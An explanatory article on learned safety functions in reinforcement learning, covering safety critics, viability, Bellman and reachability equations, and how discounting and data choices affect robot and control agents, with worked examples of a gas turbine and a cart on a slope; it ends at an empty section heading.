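# Learned safety functions in reinforcement learning: training where failure is cheap, deploying where it is not

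## Why safety has to be learned, and why learning it takes failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward in the long run, without ever being shown the right action. The method has produced programs that play Go better than any human and controllers that keep four-legged robots on their feet. Its weakness is that the agent makes mistakes as it learns, and on a physical machine a mistake can break something or hurt someone.

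A learned safety function is one response to this weakness. A safety function scores how safe a state, or an action in that state, is from future failure. Engineers can write the function by hand or have it learned from data, which usually include failures. The agent can then avoid an action with a bad score without first trying it. Most of the research comes from robotics and control engineering, where a failure is typically a fall or a collision, and nearly all the evidence concerns the machines studied in those fields.

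### States, actions and rewards

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles and speeds). The agent chooses an action, such as a command to each motor. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away weighted by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards matter less. Value functions predict the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent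 first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Since the agent does not know these values at the start, it must explore, which means sometimes taking actions whose consequences it cannot predict. The simplest exploration methods occasionally pick an action at random. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) notes that most exploration methods do not take risk into account.

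### Harm that only harm reveals

It is hard to write down what a robot must not do. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen over, but *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) argues that it is harder to specify which combinations of posture, speed and motor command lead to a fall a moment later. Control theorists can compute these combinations from an accurate model of the robot, but according to *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019), the computation takes a great deal of engineering and scales badly for many types of system.

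The remaining option is to learn from experience, but some mistakes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Ignoring an action could mean missing the high reward, and trying it could mean getting the low reward permanently, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proves a more general theorem that an algorithm either keeps consulting a human mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned in a setting without catastrophes.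 In that case, the agent can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor. With or without this exception, knowledge of what is harmful has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own cautious trials.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose letting the agent fail in a source environment where failures do little harm, fitting a safety function to what happened there, and using that function in a target environment where failures do more harm. The two environments have the same states, actions and failure indicator, a signal that is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere. The rewards may differ, as may the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state. For example, a walking robot might have to go faster in the target environment, or cross a floor with more grip.

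Knowledge about safety may plausibly carry over to the target environment. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) conjecture in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* that constraints transfer between tasks more easily than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The conjecture is more convincing for the failure indicator than for the safety function. What counts as striking a person stays the same from task to task, but which motor commands lead to a strike depends on the arm, its load and its speed, all of which may differ in the target environment.

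Plaut and colleagues (2025) also object that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its laboratory did not contain, and that learned models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. This is a problem of coverage, the extent to which the training data include the states and actions that the agent meets in the target environment. For example, a safety function fitted to falls on level ground has no training data about stairs.

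### Where the failures come from

Srinivasan and colleagues name four sources of failure data: a simulator, a robot that moves slowly, a training ground with a human present, and records of past accidents. Simulation is by far the most common.

A robot can limit the damage from each failure by moving slowly while it learns. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) observe that a robot must experience collisions to learn to avoid them. Their method estimates the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that estimate, and lets the robot speed up only where that uncertainty is low, so early collisions happen at low speed. They tried it on a small quadrotor and a radio-controlled car. The method suits collisions because their damage grows with speed, but it would help less with a robot that falls over when it moves too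 slowly.

A human supervisor can stop a harmful action, so that the data record an intervention instead of an accident. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person spent four hours watching an agent learn Atari games and blocking catastrophic moves, and a second program then learned to imitate the blocking. This prevented all catastrophes when they were of a simple kind, but the paper estimates that harder environments would take an infeasible amount of human labour. People still do this work on real robots. *BEE* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot arms on delicate manipulation, treats human corrections as indispensable because free exploration on hardware costs too much.

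Learning from records of past accidents requires no new harm. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used hospital records of patients with sepsis, some of whom had died, to train networks to recognise conditions from which death would follow whatever the doctors did next, and treatments that made such conditions likely. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, and the networks detected serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the recorded clinical interventions. Nobody could check these estimates by giving the patients different treatments. Logs in general have this limitation, because they contain only the actions that were taken.

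It can also be hard to tell from logs which action was the mistake. A crash is easy to find in a record, but *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that the action that made it inevitable may have come many steps earlier, and that in a random environment the same action may cause harm only occasionally. Human experts trace the cause of aviation accidents, but a learning algorithm has to do this by itself, so it needs to distinguish having failed from being bound to fail.

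### Failing and being bound to fail

A failure state counts as harm in itself. An unviable state is not yet a failure, but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. A car heading for a wall is in an unviable state once its braking distance exceeds the distance to the wall. At that point, a rule that forbids only failure states cannot prevent the crash.

The gas turbine of Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, shows how well such a state can hide. This short paper of 2008, from a group at Siemens and three German universities, introduced the terms "safety function" and "backup policy". A backup policy, or fallback policy, is one whose only aim is to avoid failure. The turbine should deliver as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming damages it. The simplified simulation has two state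 variables, fuel f between 0 and 1 and humming h. At each step the agent may lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05. With f′ and h′ for the values after the step, the rules are:

h′ = the larger of 2·f′·h and f′/5

reward = 4·f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

The first term of the reward increases with power, and the second penalizes humming above its natural minimum. A reward below −1 means damage, and Hans and colleagues call such a step fatal. Because of the factor 2·f′ in the first rule, humming grows at every step while the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks only below that level. This makes the system dangerous, since the fuel can change by at most 0.05 per step.

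Suppose the turbine starts at fuel 0.95 and humming 0.50, and the agent cautiously cuts fuel at every step. The table compares this with a start at the same fuel but with humming 0.40.

| Step | Fuel | Humming, start 0.50 | Reward, start 0.50 | Humming, start 0.40 | Reward, start 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.22 | 0.72 | 3.23 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.53 | 2.82 | 1.22 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 1.96 | 2.43 |
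| 4 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 1.75 | 2.94 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 5.14 | 0.96 | 4.11 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 6.68 | −0.03 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 8.02 | −1.06 (fatal) | 6.42 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.55 | | | 7.06 | −0.72 |
| 9 | 0.50 | | | 7.06 | −0.94 |
| 10 | 0.45 | | | 6.35 | −0.76 |

When humming starts at 0.50, the turbine is lost at the seventh step. When it starts at 0.40, the turbine is nearly damaged at the ninth step and then recovers. The first reward differs by only 0.01 between the two runs, so an agent that watches its reward gets no useful warning. The reward also favors the wrong action, because at humming 0.50, holding the fuel at 0.95 would earn about 3.59 on the next step, while cutting it would earn 3.22.

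No other sequence of actions would have saved the turbine. When humming is above its minimum, the reward is f′²·(4 − ((2h − 0.2)/5)²), where h is the humming before the step. The reward is negative only when h exceeds 5.1, and beyond that point more fuel or more humming lowers it further. Cutting fuel at every step keeps both fuel and humming as low as possible at every later step, so any other sequence fails by the seventh step. The state with humming 0.50 is therefore unviable. At fuel 0.95, the border of viability is at a humming of about 0.406. Even from 0.40, fuel must be cut immediately, because one step at constant fuel raises the humming to 0.76, from which the turbine cannot be saved.

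Hans and colleagues call unviable states "supercritical". Mathematicians call the set of all viable states the viability kernel, and later work on learned safety functions mostly uses that vocabulary. Heim and colleagues give an even smaller example, a spaceship that hovers above the ground, with gravity growing stronger near the surface. At the lowest height above a crash, the ship is intact but its thrusters are too weak to stop the fall. One level higher, exactly one action keeps it in the air. Their safety function counts the actions that avoid a crash, so a low score means little room for error. When outcomes are partly random, almost every state carries some risk, so the definition of viability has to be less strict. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for a set number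 of steps with a set high probability.

### What the turbine study achieved

Hans and colleagues wanted to explore the turbine's states thoroughly without taking a fatal step. Their safety function estimated, for each state and action, the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the fallback policy. They fitted the function as a quadratic to data from the exploration. The agent worked outwards from a safe starting point, trying every action estimated to be safe before going further, and switched to the fallback policy when it reached an unknown state.

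The experiment used two fallback policies. One was a simple hand-written controller that raised the fuel at 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. The other was learned from 324 recorded steps of a teacher's operation. Neither version produced a fatal step, and both covered large parts of the region that an agent can safely explore. The learned fallback policy was weaker, so the agent refused some actions sooner than it needed to and explored less. Even so, a neural network method trained on the data from either version found a policy with an average reward of 1.166, equal to the best possible.

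Two features of the turbine made it possible to learn a safety function without any failures. A safe controller was available or could be learned from a teacher, and the reward falls gradually towards −1, so the agent can learn from a near miss, such as a reward of −0.9. A failure indicator that only jumps from 0 to 1 doesn't register near misses, so a legged robot that has never fallen has had no signal from it. Hans and colleagues left open how the method would cope with many state variables and how to estimate the error of the safety function itself. Their clustering method for random environments still needed analysis, and they had not yet tried the method on a real plant. They also did not transfer the safety function to another task or machine, as Srinivasan and colleagues note in setting out their own approach.

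The number of failures an agent needs also depends on its task. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, proved that a safety constraint for one particular policy only has to permit the best safe actions and exclude the doomed actions that the policy would otherwise prefer to them. In a small simulated example with one state variable, their agent learned to stay safe from nearly every viable state after 20 episodes and only four failures, the last of them in episode 15. This is encouraging for training on hardware, but the constraint may not transfer safely to a new task, because the new policy may prefer doomed actions that the old constraint never had to exclude.

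### Simulators and the real world

By 2019, most successes of reinforcement learning had come from simulators, where an agent can try anything without consequences. That year Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that training would shift to the real world because some things, above all human behaviour, are too hard to simulate well. If so, safety during learning would become a central problem for the whole field.

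*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing robot systems still do all their learning in a simulator or on a fixed set of demonstrations. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a real robot, with the wear and supervision that involves. A simulator can run many copies of the robot at once, faster than real time, and a fall does no damage. The 2026 study does train on hardware, in more than 100 runs with a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car, but each run starts with a policy from a simulator because learning from scratch on the machine would probably be slow and very unsafe. The study also stresses that simulators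 remain imperfect, particularly for tasks that involve a lot of physical contact or camera images of complex scenes.

The forecast has been more accurate outside robotics. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of real users, with a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor does this for the reason given in 2019, that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Even there, simulated coding environments remain the main method of training. A bad trial usually annoys a user, which a company can tolerate many times a day.

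### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

Papers in this field aim for few failures while the agent learns the new task or few failures from the finished policy, but often do not specify which. Definitions of safe reinforcement learning do not clearly separate these aims. García and Fernández define it by constraints during learning "and/or" deployment, while *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires both. Eisele and colleagues explicitly aim for fewer failures during training.

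The benchmark of Ray and colleagues measures the safety of the final policy separately from safety during training. Across 18 simulated tasks, they compared several algorithms with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety. Two algorithms that adjust a penalty for unsafe contacts during training produced final policies that exceeded the safety limit by only 2 to 3% as much as PPO's did. Over the whole of training, however, they had unsafe contacts at about a quarter of PPO's rate. Some of those contacts were within the permitted limit, so the gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, but the training figure would matter more to someone who bore the consequences of every contact.

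When a safety function moves from a source to a target environment, which failures count depends on whether the agent keeps learning after the move. Srinivasan and colleagues' agent does, and they want the constraint to hold throughout that learning. A robot that runs a fixed policy from a simulator does not learn on the hardware, so only the finished policy's failures count. Safety during learning and safety of the finished policy are separate aims, and neither is strong evidence of the other. An agent may fall hundreds of times while learning a policy that never falls. A safety function may also prevent nearly every fall during training but leave behind a policy that falls once someone switches the function off.

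## How a safety function is trained

Hans and colleagues could fit their safety function as a quadratic because the turbine had only two state variables. A humanoid robot has dozens of joints, so most later work uses a neural network called a safety critic, trained with reinforcement learning. The network takes a state and an action and returns a number, which in most of this research estimates either how likely a failure is from that point on or how small the safety margin will get.

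### The probability of a future failure

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". Its critic learns from the failure indicator I(s). With F(s, a) for the critic's score, the equation behind the training is:

F(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[F(s′, a′)]

In a failure state, I(s) is 1, so the second term disappears and the score is 1. In any other state, the first term is 0, and the score is the average score one step later multiplied by the discount factor γ. Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy chooses there, and E averages over the randomness in both. An equation like this, which defines the value of one state in terms of the value of the next, is called a Bellman equation. Every episode ends at the first failure, so with γ = 1 the score is the probability that the agent ever fails.

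During training, the agent records which state followed which action. For each recorded step, the program uses the network's current estimates to compute the right-hand side of the equation, which serves as a target. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's output for F(s, a), a method called temporal-difference learning. Early on, the targets are mostly guesses, except at failures, which are observed directly. Repeated updates spread the information from these failures back to earlier states. Srinivasan and colleagues compute the targets with a second network that copies the first after a delay, because the targets would otherwise shift with every adjustment.

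*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses this approach, but trains a critic to estimate the probability of staying safe rather than the probability of failure. Its agents choose among whole courses of action, and the probability of staying safe over a long course can be very small. The network therefore maps its output to the range from 0 to 1 and then raises it to the second or fourth power, which changes how the network represents a small number but not what it estimates.

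### The worst margin still to come

The other kind of critic comes from control theory. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis starts from a model of the machine and computes, for every state, the smallest safety margin that will still occur if the agent acts as safely as it can. A negative result means that the state is unviable. Standard solvers work on a grid of states, and the memory and computing time they need grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, proposed to approximate the same function by reinforcement learning. With g(s) for the safety margin in state s, the function satisfies:

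V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one from the next state on, whichever is smaller, and the agent picks the action that keeps the latter as large as possible. For training, Fisac and colleagues added a discount:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and the current margin is the final score. Otherwise, the undiscounted rule applies. The paper's version also includes an opponent who observes the agent's action and then chooses the worst disturbance, such as a push.

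The turbine study already contained an undiscounted form of this equation. To learn a fallback policy, Hans and colleagues replaced the usual sum of rewards by the lowest reward to come:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min{ r, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

A reward r below −1 meant damage, so r + 1 serves as a safety margin. When an action's outcome is random, the outer minimum takes the worst possible next state, while later critics usually average over the possible next states.

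In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue for looking at the worst moment of an episode instead of following the common practice of limiting the sum of its costs. They point out that a car has to keep its distance all the time, and a good average distance doesn't help if it hits something once. Their objection has less force against limiting the probability of failure, because an episode that ends at the first failure has nothing to average out.

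In practice, the choice depends more on what the source environment can measure. A worst-margin critic can learn from near misses, but it needs a defined margin, which is easy to provide for the distance to an obstacle and hard for a spilled drink. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) gives another reason for a graded margin. One of the paper's critics predicts how long a fallback policy needs to bring a drone or a balancing pole back to a stable position. This time is finite in states from which the policy can recover and infinite in the others. Because a neural network is a continuous function, it smooths over the jump and gives some unrecoverable states scores similar to those of nearby recoverable ones. The paper therefore adds a critic for the worst margin.

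The maximum over actions is hard to compute in practice because a motor command can take infinitely many values. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) samples a handful of candidate actions and uses the best one. In one experiment, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 removed all observed violations, but the agent tracked its target less accurately.

### Both equations on a slope

Suppose a cart stands on a slope that gets steeper towards a cliff. It can be in five states, A to E, with safety margins of 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1. E is the bottom of the cliff and the only failure state. In A and B the agent can brake to hold the cart in place or let it roll to the next state. In C and D the brakes no longer hold, and the cart rolls to the next state whatever the agent does, so both states are unviable. The table gives the score of each action if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

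| State and action | Failure probability, γ = 1 | Failure probability, γ = 0.9 | Worst margin, γ = 1 | Worst margin, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brake | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A, roll | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.1 |
| B, brake | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B, roll | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | −0.17 |
| C, either | 1 | 0.81 | −1 | −0.52 |
| D, either | 1 | 0.90 | −1 | −0.80 |
| E | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both calculations start at the cliff and work backwards. The failure score is 1 in E, 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 in D, 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 in C, and 0.9 · 0.81 = 0.73 for rolling on from B. The discounted margin is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−1) = −0.8 in D, 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · (−0.8) = −0.52 in C, and 0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · (−0.52) = −0.17 for rolling on from B. Without a discount, both critics' scores separate braking from rolling on in B sharply. Discounting keeps the boundary in the right place, but the scores on the unsafe side shrink towards zero with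 distance from the cliff.

### What the discount hides

On a longer slope, discounting can make a dangerous action look safe. With a discount of 0.9, an action certain to cause failure 30 steps later scores 0.9³⁰ = 0.042, so an agent that refuses actions scoring 0.05 or more will accept it. The score also can't be read as the probability of failure, because an action with a 4.7% chance of failure at the next step gets the same score.

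SQRL's critic looks only a few steps ahead by default. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, an action that is certain to lead to failure in six steps scores 0.118, so the agent refuses it. If the failure is seven steps away, the action scores 0.082 and the agent accepts it. Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. A short look-ahead does no harm if the last chance to avoid a failure comes just before it.

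The gas turbine shows what happens otherwise. At fuel 0.95 and humming 0.40, holding the fuel for one step makes damage unavoidable. If the agent cuts fuel from then on, the damage comes at the seventh step. A perfectly trained critic with SQRL's default settings would score the initial hold at 0.082 and accept it. One step later, it would reject every action, but by then none could prevent the damage.

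The worst-margin critic has a similar weakness. Suppose the cart's brakes fail in A and B as well, so it is certain to go over the cliff wherever it starts. The discounted margin in A is then 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · (−0.17) = 0.25. This is positive, so the critic wrongly classes A as safe. Raising the threshold above zero can compensate, but Castellano, Min and colleagues note in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (2024) that no simple rule connects the discount to the threshold it requires, and a threshold set too high makes the agent refuse harmless actions.

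Setting γ to 1 removes the distortion but makes the function harder to learn. When γ is below 1, the Bellman equation is a contraction, which means that each time a program applies it to every state at once, the largest error in its estimates shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. With γ at 0.9, 44 such rounds are enough to reduce any initial error to 1% of its size, and with γ at 0.99 it can take up to 459. With γ at 1, the error is not guaranteed to shrink, and the equation may have many solutions. For example, braking in B leads back to B, so the equation only requires the score for braking there to equal itself, and a failure probability of 0, 0.5 or 1 satisfies it. Hans and colleagues had the same problem in 2008. Their equation holds even if every action gets the same score, as long as that score is at or below the lowest possible reward, so they specified that they wanted a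 "non-trivial" solution.

### A critic with only two values

Castellano and colleagues keep γ at 1 and allow only two scores, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. Their equation is:

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

Here i(s) is the failure indicator. An action is unsafe if the state is already a failure or if every action in the next state is unsafe. The equation still has several solutions, but Castellano and colleagues proved that, in environments without randomness, all are usable except the one that labels everything unsafe. In each usable solution, the states with an action labelled safe form an invariant safe set, where the agent can stay for ever without failing. This set may leave out some safe states but never includes a doomed one. On the slope, one solution labels both A and B safe, and another labels only A safe. The second is a solution only because the cart can't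 return from B to A. If it could, B would have to be labelled safe too.

The researchers give the network some actions that they know to be safe, for example in states close to the system's balance point, to keep it away from the useless solution. Training then alternates between collecting data and fitting the network to them. The agent runs ten episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network classes as safe. The program labels each recorded step with the right-hand side of the equation, adds the steps labelled unsafe to the examples known to be safe, and trains the network as a classifier until it gets every label right. Because this changes the network, some labels may change too, so the program recomputes them and repeats the fitting until the network and labels agree.

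They compared this binary critic with the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues, using a discount of 0.9999, on a simulated pendulum that must not fall below the horizontal. The binary critic led to fewer failures during training. After training, an agent that chose at random among the actions it permitted was safe in almost every episode. The discounted critic reached full safety only with high thresholds, which permitted a narrower range of actions. The result is encouraging, but the pendulum has only two state variables, five possible actions and no randomness. The proof also covers only exact solutions of the equation, whereas a network satisfies the equation only on the recorded data.

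### Looking further ahead

Another way to handle the discount is to start it low and raise it towards 1 during training. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) see two problems with this. First, the discount must be below 1 for stability but close to 1 for accuracy, so there is always a trade-off between the two. Second, information about a failure moves back only one state per update. On the slope, the first update that uses the fall from D to E changes only D's score, and the agent has to revisit C and then B before their scores reflect the cliff.

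Their method uses more steps of recorded data at a time. It draws a random number of steps, n, and finds the worst margin recorded over those steps. With probability δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1, it also takes into account the network's estimate for the final state. Omitting that estimate the rest of the time makes the equation a contraction. A separate parameter, λ, sets the look-ahead, which averages 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 100 steps at λ = 0.99.

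Chen and colleagues trained critics for a simulated humanoid robot that random events knocked off balance. On flat ground, their critic signalled danger for 99.98% of the time between the start of an episode and the loss of balance. The discounted one-step critic did so for 22% of that time, and it also classed 49% of doomed states as safe. With λ = 0.5, or two steps on average, the figure was 57%. Each critic had only 2,000 training steps, so the comparison partly measures how fast they learn. On the physical robot in the same task, an average of two steps did at least as well as 100, possibly because noisy sensors make distant events hard to predict.

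*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the discount in Fisac and colleagues' equation as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that preserves the undiscounted theory's boundary between safe and unsafe states. It reports close agreement with exact solutions in numerical experiments.

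A safety function can also be trained without a Bellman equation. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, label each recorded state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether a failure followed within the next H steps, and train a classifier on the labels. A distant failure counts for less in training than an imminent one, because something after the recorded state may have caused it. An extra term in the loss discourages sudden drops in the classifier's score along safe stretches. Foresight is still limited, but the limit is now an explicit number of steps. In their tests, longer horizons caught more of the slowly developing falls, but were harder to learn and could make the robot too cautious under changed conditions.

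### Whose future the critic predicts

Whether an action is safe depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the cart's agent flips a coin to choose between braking and rolling in A and B. It will eventually go over the cliff, so the true probability of failure is 1 even after it brakes in A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the scores are 0.49 for braking in A, 0.60 for rolling in A or braking in B, and 0.73 for rolling in B. With a threshold of 0.1, a critic trained on this agent's behaviour would reject all four actions, although three of them are harmless for an agent that brakes in time.

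Srinivasan and colleagues describe how early training data affects a safety critic. An agent that has just started to learn behaves almost at random, so its records often show a cautious action followed by a reckless one and then a fall. A critic trained on all these records learns to rate the cautious action as dangerous. But if the agent collected only careful behaviour, the critic could not learn which actions are dangerous.

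They solve this by training the critic on the policy that it restricts. The task policy proposes actions, the critic rejects those that score above the threshold, and the critic is trained to predict how often the restricted policy fails. On the slope, once the critic rejects rolling in B, the agent always brakes there, so the score for rolling from A to B falls to 0 and the critic allows it. This definition is circular because the critic and the restricted policy depend on each other, so the two have to improve together.

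Srinivasan and colleagues' implementation departs from the definition in how it chooses the next action a′ in the training target. The recorded episodes come from the restricted policy, but a′ comes from the unrestricted one, so the trained critic doesn't estimate quite the same quantity as the one in their theory. They used the unrestricted policy because the critic initially predicted that most actions would fail, and it would have rejected many safe ones that earn reward.

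Other safety functions assume a different policy after the action being scored. Hans and colleagues assume that the agent switches to the fallback policy. In their equation, Fisac and colleagues assume that the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step on. This permits the most actions, but the score is right only if the agent can act that safely when it has to. Yu and colleagues object that a policy built directly on this equation always takes the safest action, even far from danger, where a robot arm could work fast. They replace the maximum over actions with the value of the action that the task policy would take, and train a single policy for both reward and safety.

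This choice affects whether the score can be reused in another environment. A score based on a fallback policy remains valid when the agent gets a new task, as long as the dynamics stay the same and the fallback policy remains available. If the score is based on the task policy instead, it describes only the old policy, and a new one that drives closer to obstacles may fail more often than the critic predicts. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues use a fallback policy because it doesn't depend on the agent's later goals.

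### SQRL's training loop

Before training, the researchers set the threshold and the discount. They tune both in the source environment, because trying out values in the target environment would cause failures there. The program then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts for a set number of steps with its unrestricted task policy and saves what happened in a large store. After each step it updates this policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards varied behaviour as well as high return. If the agent fails, the simulator puts it back at a starting state.
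2. The agent runs several complete episodes under the restriction. In each state it samples actions from the task policy and discards those that the critic scores above the threshold.
3. Among the remaining actions, it prefers those that score just under the threshold.
4. These episodes go into a separate, smaller store, which holds recent behaviour.
5. The program updates the critic on the smaller store, using the squared difference between its scores and the targets.

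By default, the critic is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the agent takes 500,000 steps in the source environment. The task policy and the critic are then transferred to the target environment.

The third step makes the agent choose the riskiest actions it is allowed to take, because the critic's errors matter most near the threshold. The critic learns little when it scores an action 0.01 and nothing goes wrong. But if it scores an action 0.09 and the robot keeps falling over, the score is too low, and correcting it changes which actions the agent may take.

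As the critic improves, the restricted policy fails less often, and the smaller store loses the data from earlier failures. Ju and colleagues warn that a critic trained this way can forget failures it once predicted correctly. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, also lists forgetting among the obstacles to any safety guarantee for learned critics. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate stores and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each. This keeps rare failures in the training data, but some of them come from old, less capable policies, whose data Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to discard. Neither study compares the two arrangements directly.

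### When the critic is too confident

Even with a suitable equation and suitable data, a critic has to extrapolate to actions that the data don't contain. Some of its failure scores for these actions will be too low, and these errors do the most damage because an agent that looks for actions with low scores is likely to find them.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, change the loss so that the critic errs towards caution. Their method, CSC, adapts a technique from learning on fixed data sets, conservative Q-learning, which keeps reward estimates low for unfamiliar actions. Since a high score means danger here, they reverse the sign. The program minimizes:

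α · ( E_data[F(s, a)] − E_policy[F(s, a)] ) + ½ · E_data[ (F(s, a) − target)² ]

Both averages in the first bracket use states from the data. E_data uses the actions recorded in those states, and E_policy uses the actions that the current policy would choose. Minimizing the whole expression lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises the scores of the policy's actions. These effects cancel where the policy matches the data, but the score rises where the policy prefers actions that are rare in the data. The last term is the usual squared error, and α sets the strength of the correction.

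The size of the correction is easy to work out if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives:

F(s, a) = target + α · (p/d − 1)

Here p is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and d is the action's share of the data for that state. Suppose the agent braked in 90% of the recorded cases and rolled in 10%, while the current policy chooses each action half the time. With α = 0.05, the score for rolling rises by 0.20, and the score for braking falls by 0.02. If the data contain no rolling, the loss sets no upper bound on its score, so only the limits of the network stop it from rising.

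The calculation also shows that the critic overestimates risk on average over the policy's actions, but not for every action. An action that is more common in the data than in the policy gets a score slightly below its target. The target is probably accurate because such actions are familiar, but a safety filter checks one action at a time and may let through an action whose risk is just over the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use this overestimate in a bound on the probability of failure, which also concerns an average.

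A second remedy is to train several critics from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the spread is a rough measure of uncertainty. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics to predict future costs and uses the highest prediction, so that one low estimate isn't enough to get an action accepted. Ju and colleagues use a slightly less strict method. They average the most pessimistic predictions, a measure called conditional value at risk, and use the spread to adjust how strongly the safety filter intervenes.

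Ensembles deal with a lack of data, but an outcome can also be uncertain because the environment is random. A drone in gusty wind might have a comfortable margin on average and still crash in one flight out of twenty. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore train critics that predict the whole distribution of the worst margin as quantiles. With 20 quantiles, the lowest represents the worst 5% of outcomes, and the next represents the 5% above that. Each quantile has its own target, built like the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. The fallback policy learns from the mean of all the quantiles, but the agent decides whether an action is safe using the mean of only the worst ones, for instance the worst 10%, which would include the drone's crashes.

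Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues combine the two techniques and train an ensemble of such critics. However, all members train on the same batches of data and differ only in their starting points. If the simulator has no wind, every quantile that each critic predicts is for still air, so the critics' predictions may agree and all be wrong.

### Training inside a learned world model

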